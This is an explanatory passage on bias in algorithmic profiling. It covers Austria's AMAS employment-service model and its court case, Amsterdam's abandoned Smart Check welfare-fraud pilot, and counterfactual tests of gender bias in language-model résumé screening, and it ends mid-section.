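AMAS made a short-term prediction, the chance that a person would work for at least 90 days in the next seven months, and a long-term one, the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. It then sorted people into three groups:

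- **Group A** had a short-term chance above 66%. AMS planned to give them less support because they would probably find work anyway.
- **Group B** was everyone in between, and most of the training and other support was meant for them.
- **Group C** had a long-term chance below 25%. AMS planned to refer them to outside organisations for cheaper help.

AMS justified this by saying that expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in Groups A and C. Accounts differ on how much Group C would have lost. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) states that people in Group C would have received no support measures from AMS itself. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that they kept access to 90% to 95% of the measures and lost only expensive specialised training.

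AMS had separate models for four populations (people with complete work records, people with gaps in them, people with a "migration background" and young adults) and for 12 points in a spell of unemployment. With two predictions each, that made 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 models. AMS released only two of them, as Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*. The best-known one makes the short-term prediction for people with complete records. It is a logistic regression, which adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total *s* into a probability:

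chance of finding work = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

These are some of the points, counted from a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship and no health impairment:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| **Starting value** | 0.10 |
| **Woman** | −0.14 |
| **Care duties (women only)** | −0.15 |
| **Aged 30 to 49** | −0.13 |
| **Aged 50 or over** | −0.70 |
| **Citizen of another EU country** | +0.16 |
| **Citizen of a non-EU country** | −0.05 |
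| **Health impairment** | −0.67 |

Education, occupation, region and work record add or subtract further points. Suppose these bring a man's total to 0.71. A woman who is identical in every other respect has 0.57, or 0.42 if she also has care duties:

| | Total | Predicted chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Man, with or without care duties** | 0.71 | 67.0% | A |
| **Woman without care duties** | 0.57 | 63.9% | B |
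| **Woman with care duties** | 0.42 | 60.3% | B |

The deduction for being a woman is small compared with the one for being over 50, but it is enough to move her into another group. In this case it gets her more help than the man. (AMS later explained that the regression was only a simplified representation of the procedure it really used, so its own scores may have differed somewhat.)

### Judging a person by a group's average

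Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging an individual by a group's average. It doesn't require prejudice, and the average may be correct.

Suppose 100 women have the record that gives a man a 67% chance. Employers treat 80 of them like the man, so their chance is also 67%. The other 20 are looking for work in firms that avoid hiring women, and their chance is 51.5%. The average is 63.9%, and the model assigns this figure to all 100. The figure is accurate for the group as a whole, but it is 3.1 percentage points too low for the 80 and 12.4 points too high for the 20, who need help most.

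The man's 67% is also an average over people who share his recorded characteristics, and any statistical prediction works this way. Using sex as an input raises another objection, because women's lower average may partly result from discrimination by employers. If AMS gives a woman less training because of that average, it adds another disadvantage.

Removing sex from the formula might not help, since other inputs, such as occupation, could act as proxies for it. The model would also overestimate the chances of finding work for women who face discrimination, much as the COMPAS version that ignored sex overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

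### What the employment service said in its defence

*An algorithm for the unemployed*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, quotes AMS board member Johannes Kopf as arguing that the system took the reality of the labour market into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself". By this reasoning, if employers are less willing to hire women, a formula that treated the sexes alike would give caseworkers a false picture. AMS similarly defended counting care duties only for women, saying its data showed that such duties hardly affected men's job prospects.

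AMS also pointed out that caseworkers could overrule the score. Kopf told critics that AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women, and that women were underrepresented in Group C. People under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. AMS said it had set the thresholds so that doubtful cases would tend to fall into Group B, which would get the most help.

This is a better defence than the claim that a model cannot discriminate. A prediction does no harm until somebody acts on it, and AMS could in principle have used an unequal prediction to direct more help to women. But the protections lay outside the model, and AMS or the government could withdraw them without changing it. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the policy requiring equal funding for men and women had recently been discontinued.

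### The main criticisms

Allhutter and colleagues studied the system's documentation and official correspondence but had no access to the data. They argue that the model does not simply reflect reality, because AMS chose which part of reality to measure. The law allowed AMS to collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but it used none. Employers' reluctance to hire mothers therefore appeared in the model only as a deduction from mothers' scores.

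The model's categories were also crude. It divided all occupations into production and services, and treated women as one group although some industries prefer to hire them. The rule on care duties could also hurt men. A father raising three children alone got no deduction, so the model might place him in Group A, where he would get less support than a mother in the same situation.

Allhutter and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. People in Group C would get less help and find work less often, so the model, once updated with these outcomes, would give similar people even lower scores. Caseworkers could interrupt the loop by overruling the score, which AMS intended only as a "second opinion". But AMS introduced the system partly to save time, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences concluded that it would do so only if caseworkers mostly accepted its classifications.

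AMS reported that between 80% and 91% of predictions were correct in the subgroups for which it released figures. It released no figures for most of the 96 models. For people with a "migration background", it gave a figure for those unemployed for six months but not for those who had just registered.

### A test on young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test AMAS's fairness empirically. They linked a survey of people who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014 to official employment records and selected the 678 who were under 25. They rebuilt AMAS's model for young adults from its published coefficients, applied it to 30% of the sample, and checked who had worked for at least 90 days in the following seven months. Because AMS excluded young adults from Group C, the model could place them only in Group A or B.

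AMAS misclassified 33% of the people in the sample. Half of those it placed in Group A did not find work and would have needed the support. Of the people who did find work, it had placed only 15% in Group A. Only about a third of the sample found work, so putting everyone in Group B would have been about as accurate.

Unexpectedly, the model overestimated young women's chances of finding work more often than young men's. Young women found work more often than young men by nine percentage points, but the model placed them in Group A more often by 19 points. The reported figures imply that it put about 21% of the women and 2% of the men there. Among those who did not find work, and so should have been in Group B, it wrongly placed about 19% of the women in Group A and almost none of the men. These women would have lost priority for support.

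The test covered about 200 people, with only around 20 in Group A, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some people may have found work because AMS helped them, and the researchers could not separate that effect. They also report taking base-10 logarithms of the published odds ratios, although logistic regression normally uses natural logarithms. If they did not convert the numbers, all the predicted chances were too close to 50% and too few people reached Group A. Such an error would not change how the model ranked people, but it ranked them poorly. In random pairs of one person who found work and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

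### Why a model's weights can mislead

Critics objected to a formula that took points off women, while Achterhold and colleagues found women's scores too high, probably because the two groups examined different models. Kayser-Bril and other critics had objected to the −0.14 for women in the model for people with complete work records. Achterhold and colleagues instead tested the model for young adults, in which being a woman added 0.20 points, so their results don't show how AMAS would have treated women over 25.

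Even within one model, the weight for sex does not by itself determine how women fare. It measures the difference between a woman and a man with the same values for every other input, but women and men often differ on those inputs. The young-adult model also subtracted 1.05 points from women with care duties, so a young mother scored 0.85 points below a young father with the same record, although childless young women had higher predicted chances than comparable men. Similarly, women could be underrepresented in Group C despite a negative weight if they had more education or steadier work records than men.

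A negative weight may also be too small. Suppose that women like the one with 63.9% in the earlier table really have a 59% chance, because employers discriminate more than the weight reflects. The formula then lowers these women's scores for being women but still overestimates their chances. Only a comparison of predictions with outcomes can reveal this error.

Weights are still worth publishing, because they prove that a system uses sex and show how the score differs between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. A lawyer needs this evidence for a claim of direct discrimination. But weights can't replace error rates for women and men, and those rates have to be read alongside the consequences of each error, since a mistakenly good score from a bank gets a woman a loan, while one from AMAS gets her less help.

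### Which corrections worked

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the gaps. Only one could be applied directly to AMAS, because the others require training a new model. It adjusts the finished decisions so that error rates are about equal for women and men, using different thresholds for each sex. For the rest, the researchers trained an ordinary regression on their own data and then corrected it. The gaps in the table are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points:

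| | Correct predictions | Gap in Group A placements | Wrongly in Group A, of those without work | Gap in that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AMAS** | 67% | 19 | 7% | 19 |
| **AMAS, decisions adjusted** | 64% | 2 | 11% | 4 |
| **New model** | 69% | 30 | 13% | 23 |
| **New model, data reweighted** | 66% | 10 | 11% | 9 |
| **New model, data transformed to hide sex** | 64% | 9 | 19% | 6 |
| **New model, trained with a fairness limit** | 66% | 12 | 13% | 0 |
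| **New model, decisions adjusted** | 65% | 3 | 17% | 3 |

All five corrections reduced the gaps considerably and lowered accuracy by a few points. The new model without any correction had larger gaps than AMAS, so retraining on recent or local data alone would not have solved the problem. Reweighting made some people count more than others during training. A man who had found work counted as 1.15 people and a woman who had found work as 0.85, which weakened the link between being a woman and finding a job.

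Achterhold and colleagues conclude that such methods can help meaningfully in practice. The result for AMAS itself is less encouraging than the small gap suggests, because the share of people wrongly denied priority rose from 7% to 11%. Judging from the reported figures, it fell from about 19% to 14% for women but rose from almost zero to about 10% for men, so much of the equality came from making more mistakes about men. The model trained with a fairness limit removed the gap in this error without raising the overall rate, which stayed at 13%, as in the uncorrected new model. But correcting for bias cannot add information missing from the data, and this model was still no more accurate than putting everyone in Group B.

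### When a lower score helps

In most of the systems described so far, one end of the scale is plainly better for the person. In AMAS, both ends led to less support, so a deduction helped a woman if it moved her from group A to B, harmed her if it moved her from B to C, and made no difference if she stayed in the same group.

Suppose the long-term model also subtracted 0.14 points for women. A man with a predicted chance of 27% would be in Group B, while an otherwise identical woman would have 24.3% and fall into Group C. She would get less help because AMS estimated that her prospects were worse than his.

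If AMS had given the most support to people with the lowest chances, as some countries' employment services do, a negative weight for women would always have worked in their favour. AMS rejected that approach because it wanted to spend money where it made the most difference. But AMAS did not predict how much difference support would make. Suppose training raises one woman's chance of a job from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first benefits four times as much, but a system based only on the chance of finding work may put her in Group C and train the second. AMS chose a target variable that did not match its aim, which is the same kind of mistake as using health-care costs to measure illness.

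### Insurance prices and the Test-Achats ruling

European insurers used to make the same argument that Kopf made for AMAS. Young women had fewer serious car accidents than young men, so insurers charged them less. A 2004 EU directive required equal prices for men and women but let member states make exceptions if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012.

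The court did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive treated women and men as comparable for insurance, and that an exception with no end date defeated the aim of equal treatment. The ruling raised prices for some women. If a company insures equal numbers of young men and young women, and claims average €1,000 for the men and €600 for the women, a common price of €800 makes each young woman pay €200 more. But a careful young man no longer pays extra because other young men have more accidents.

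In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court accepted accuracy as a reason to use sex in COMPAS. *Test-Achats* concerned insurance, so it did not directly decide whether AMAS was lawful, but it much weakens the argument in Europe that accurate statistics justify using gender. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that AMAS probably violated the EU directive on equal treatment in employment, and that caseworkers' discretion "would be no defense".

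AMS had one argument that the insurers lacked. EU law allows some measures that give women specific advantages to make up for disadvantages at work, and extra training for women who face discrimination might qualify. That could justify using sex to move a woman from Group A to Group B, but not from Group B to Group C.

### The case in the Austrian courts

The legal case over AMAS was about data protection, so the courts never ruled on its use of gender. In August 2020 Austria's Data Protection Authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021. It found that AMS had no sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling, and that caseworkers might simply adopt the scores, which would make the scores automated decisions prohibited under the GDPR. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It held that the law governing AMS did provide a sufficient legal basis, and that the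 scores were not automated decisions because caseworkers had the final say.

The authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment two weeks after the EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA credit scores. The court agreed with AMS that the law allowed the agency to process the data. The statute, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung*, lists sex among the permitted data. But the court also held that a score that largely determines a person's group is an automated decision even if a caseworker has the final say. The lower court had not established how much weight caseworkers gave the score, so it had to hear the case again.

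On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that caseworkers always interviewed the job seeker first, were trained to make their own assessments, and could correct a score without the software changing it back. AMS also monitored how often they did so. The court saw no sign that caseworkers would let the score determine their assessments. Its finding rested largely on AMS's instructions and controls, and AMS had never required caseworkers nationwide to use the system under everyday time pressure.

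Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. No such appeal is publicly known. The victory came too late to save AMAS, because the ban had also covered storing the data and AMS had deleted everything in autumn 2020. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf said that almost all of the roughly €2.5 million investment was lost and that AMS would not revive the system. He said a new one would probably use AI instead of regressions. It might then have no single coefficient for sex to publish.

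## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Outsiders were the first to test whether AMAS was fair to women, but Amsterdam set out to test its own program, Smart Check, for bias. The city developed Smart Check between 2019 and 2023 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It measured the program's bias, tried to correct it, and cancelled the project when the correction did not last. Officials were this careful because other Dutch authorities had done serious harm with similar programs.

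The worst case was in the national childcare benefits system, where officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, recounts that the accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and that the government resigned in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had discriminated by nationality. In a separate case in February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a state system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the law behind SyRI did not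 strike a fair balance between finding fraud and protecting privacy.

Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that its inputs covered people's mental health history, relationships and languages. The score was biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. It did not use nationality, but fluency in Dutch is an obvious proxy. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have foreseen the harm to migrant mothers by examining the model's categories before using it. Rotterdam said it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

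### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser. The Smart Check algorithm was supposed to take over the caseworker's initial screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

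The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets had raised her score.

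The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that the label "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose lab the city consulted, warned that the model could learn the caseworkers' past biases from such records.

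According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the project in the Algorithm Register, a flagged application would go through three human checks. One employee would confirm that the application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to grant the benefit.

### Reviewers and objectors

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. They answered the council's questions, but in March 2022 it advised against any further use of the model.

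openresearch.amsterdam, a site that carries the city's account, lists the council's objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor. They also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and without enough democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs, then carried on.

The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and such a low rate makes screening difficult for any program. A very good program might catch 80% of the frauds and wrongly flag 5% of other applicants. Among 10,000 applicants, it would correctly flag 240 and wrongly flag 485, so about two in three flagged people would be innocent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, so this calculation somewhat overstates the share of its flags that would be wrong.

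### What the first tests found

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later published figures for this first model that show how much depends on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, as a share of everyone** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
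| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who should not have been flagged** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse by the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse by the last. The measures gave different results because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the test and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Unequal base rates were also the reason ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS.

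The city chose the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and thought the last measure was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. But innocent people in the two groups can have different chances of being flagged even when the false positive share is equal. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

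By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which developers of such systems rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

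### Three ways to correct a model

Developers can correct a model by changing the data it learns from, the way it learns or the way people use its scores. (Researchers later tried all three on AMAS.) Amsterdam changed the data, by reweighting them. This method gives each old case a weight:

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose the city has 1,000 old cases, 600 of Western nationals and 400 of non-Western nationals. Investigators judged 240 of the Western and 260 of the non-Western cases worth investigating, which is half of all cases. If nationality had made no difference, the numbers would have been 300 and 200. The city therefore gives each Western case judged worth investigating a weight of 300/240 = 1.25, and each non-Western one a weight of 200/260 = 0.77. The cases judged not worth investigating get weights of 300/360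 = 0.83 and 200/140 = 1.43. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so an input that only reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict which cases are.

Reweighting changes no labels and works with many kinds of model, but it also removes the whole difference between groups, including any part that is real. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical model in which a minority group was ill more often (13.5% against 10%) and every label was correct. Reweighting made the rates of missed cases more equal, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. The model missed about 82 more sick people per 10,000 members of that group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

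In a fraud check, people whose cases are missed usually avoid an investigation, so the same shift would help the group with the higher recorded rate. It would harm the other group, whose members would be flagged more often.

A developer can instead constrain the training, so that the algorithm looks for a model that is both accurate and even-handed. One way is to add a penalty for unequal results:

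total cost = errors per 1,000 people + λ × gap between groups in percentage points

Suppose one model makes 100 errors with a gap of ten points, and another makes 110 errors with a gap of two. With λ, the weight on the gap, set to 1, the totals are 110 and 112, so the algorithm selects the first model. With λ set to 2, they are 120 and 114, so it selects the second. Somebody has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth ten more errors. The developer also needs to know the sensitive attribute of everyone in the training data. A gap that is small in those data may be larger among new applicants.

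The third option keeps the model unchanged and sets a different threshold for each group. If Smart Check wrongly flagged too many non-Dutch applicants at 0.56, the city could raise their threshold to 0.62. This needs no retraining, but the city would have to know each applicant's nationality when it made the decision. It would also investigate a Dutch applicant with a score of 0.60 but not a non-Dutch applicant with the same score.

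Setting different thresholds for different groups may be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Europe, separate thresholds for women and men could count as direct discrimination, unless the exception for compensatory measures applied. Reweighting is legally safer because two people with the same inputs still get the same score, although the developer used nationality to choose the weights.

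### From a successful test to a failed pilot

On the test data, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

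The improvement was limited. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city missed because it had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could also hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

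The pilot began in spring 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Its bias changed direction:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by sex | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers** | Women | Dutch |
| **First model** | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| **Reweighted model, on test data** | Men | About equal |
| **Reweighted model, in the pilot** | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

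The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that should have been flagged. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

Lighthouse's evidence on performance is more detailed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. But the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot or the model replaced them completely. If it replaced them, the only comparison is with caseworkers'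 results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

### Why the bias changed direction

Chance could explain some of the change. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women (11%) and 72 of the men (9%). That is 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 264 women and 216 men, also a difference of 22%, chance would be unlikely to explain it. The city may therefore be right to call the bias "inconclusive", even if its account is too generous about the model's performance.

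The model was also trained on people already under suspicion, but in the pilot the city applied it to everyone who asked for help. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of all applications deserve it, as in the training data, a third of the flags are wrong. If only 7% do, 87% of the flags are wrong. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for the pilot. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrongful flags, but would not necessarily have made them equal across groups.

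The same mismatch could have made the city overcorrect for nationality. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, so they may have sent Dutch people to the investigators on weaker grounds. A smaller share of the Dutch people in the old records would then have deserved investigation, even if Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in general made equally many mistakes. Reweighting to remove that difference would make Dutch applicants' scores too high once the model was used on everybody. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't explain why the model wrongly flagged men more often on the test data but women more often in the pilot, because the city never reweighted by sex.

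The standard for a mistake may also have changed. A flag counted as wrong if an investigator disagreed with it, and investigators' decisions had real consequences only in the pilot. If investigators became more reluctant to confirm flags against women, for example, the model's measured bias against women would have risen even though its scores stayed the same.

Amsterdam's pilot is a rare public test of a fairness correction on live decisions, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how often such corrections fail. Ionescu and colleagues found hidden drawbacks even though their simulated test cases came from the same population as the training data, which is seldom true in real deployments. Meta's correction to its housing advertisements did reduce the gaps in live use, but Meta's system keeps adjusting, whereas Amsterdam set its weights before the pilot and couldn't change them while it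 ran.

### "Fairness and Abstraction"

Four years before the pilot, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as courts and welfare offices, and not of the model, which is only one part. A developer who ignores the rest of the system can fall into one of five "traps".

The framing trap is the failure to consider the whole system in which people use a model. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a risk score guaranteed to have limited racial disparity. If judges follow the score only some of the time, or overrule it more often for one race, the guarantee doesn't cover their decisions. Amsterdam partly avoided this trap by measuring its caseworkers' bias and planning human checks. But it tested fairness at the point where the model flagged somebody. If the employee checking the flags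 dismissed wrong ones more readily for some groups than for others, the burden of actual investigations would have differed from the published figures.

Selbst and colleagues describe a "portability trap", in which a tool is moved into a setting it was not designed for. They warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. Smart Check was used within a single city's welfare office, but it was trained on people already under suspicion and then applied to all applicants, with poor results. An ordinary statistical check of the training sample would also have revealed that danger.

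The warning about formalism in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" fits the case best. The paper argues that no mathematical definition captures everything people mean by fairness. The law, for example, also considers reasons and procedures. Firing someone because of her sex is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. Amsterdam reduced fairness to equal false positive shares. The Participation Council's complaints about privacy and democratic control would have stood even if those shares had been equal. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that its questions about profiling were political and ethical, "and that's something you cannot put into a checkbox".

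*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises the other two traps. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", but the pilot was too short to show whether he was right. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology.

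The traps are broad enough to fit almost any failed project, so Smart Check's failure is only modest support for the theory. Considering the whole system also supports the opposing argument, because that system includes biased caseworkers.

### Did the safeguards work?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

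One reading is that the safeguards worked. The city looked for bias, found it, and stopped after about 1,600 applications, while the childcare scandal lasted six years. But De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found the decision difficult because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

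A few weeks before the cancellation, the city executive had likewise agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. It did so in a letter to its audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), where it also promised to discuss with the council how far the city could rule bias out. A draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists the protections in the human process: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. None of these measures would reveal whether caseworkers still flag women more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

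The other reading is that the city should never have automated this task. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, and had "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In early November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model would always risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) describes a wider call among humanities scholars for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether some technologies should be built at all.

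A better sample and a higher threshold might have produced a fair model, so the pilot does not prove that one is impossible. But bias was never the only objection to automation. The Participation Council also objected to giving every applicant a risk score in order to catch a few, and a more accurate model would answer only part of that objection. The city had to show that Smart Check was better than its caseworkers, and by the journalists' figures it was not. That was enough reason to stop, but the caseworkers' own bias still needed to be addressed.

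Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart had suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone picked out by mistake might get an unnecessary letter, but nobody would search their home.

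## Résumé screening by language models

An employer can screen résumés with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without training it on past cases as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The developer has trained the model on an enormous amount of text, and further trained it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A recruiter only has to paste in a vacancy and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so most researchers look for discrimination with an experiment that social scientists first used on human employers.

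### Correspondence tests on people and on models

In a correspondence test, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in signals of identity, usually the name, and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with names common among white Americans got callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with names common among Black Americans. Because of the random assignment, differences in résumé quality can't explain the gap, although employers may also have inferred social class from the names.

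Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between women and men was not significant, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

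Language models are easier to test for bias than human recruiters because each request starts afresh. A researcher can submit the same résumé twice under different names, which a recruiter would notice. In an early study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how closely a résumé matches a vacancy. Résumés with men's names scored significantly higher in 52% of the tests, and those with women's names in 11%.

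### Counting the pairs that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the Kline experiment to language models. They invented pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, giving both applicants in a pair the same education and work history but different names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and asked it to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

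A pair in which both applicants get the same answer reveals no preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers in 2,577 pairs. It accepted only the man in 1,750 of them and only the woman in 827, so

gap = (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92 percentage points

McNemar's test measures whether chance could easily produce such an uneven split. If the model had no preference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour the man or the woman. With *b* and *c* standing for the two counts,

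χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (923 − 1)² / 2,577 = 329.9

Tossing a fair coin gives a value above 3.84 only one time in 20. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

| Model | Only the man accepted | Only the woman accepted | Gap in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men | 329.9 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women | 1,535.2 |
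| **GPT-4o-mini** | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women | 377.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1,873 | 1,886 | 0.03 for women | 0.04 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 1,738 | 1,684 | 0.11 for men | 0.8 |

The test treats every pair as independent, although several pairs applied for each vacancy. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole vacancies, and reached the same conclusions.

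GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the other 12 models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overcorrected and has since improved. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of the training.

### Interviews for women, higher pay for men

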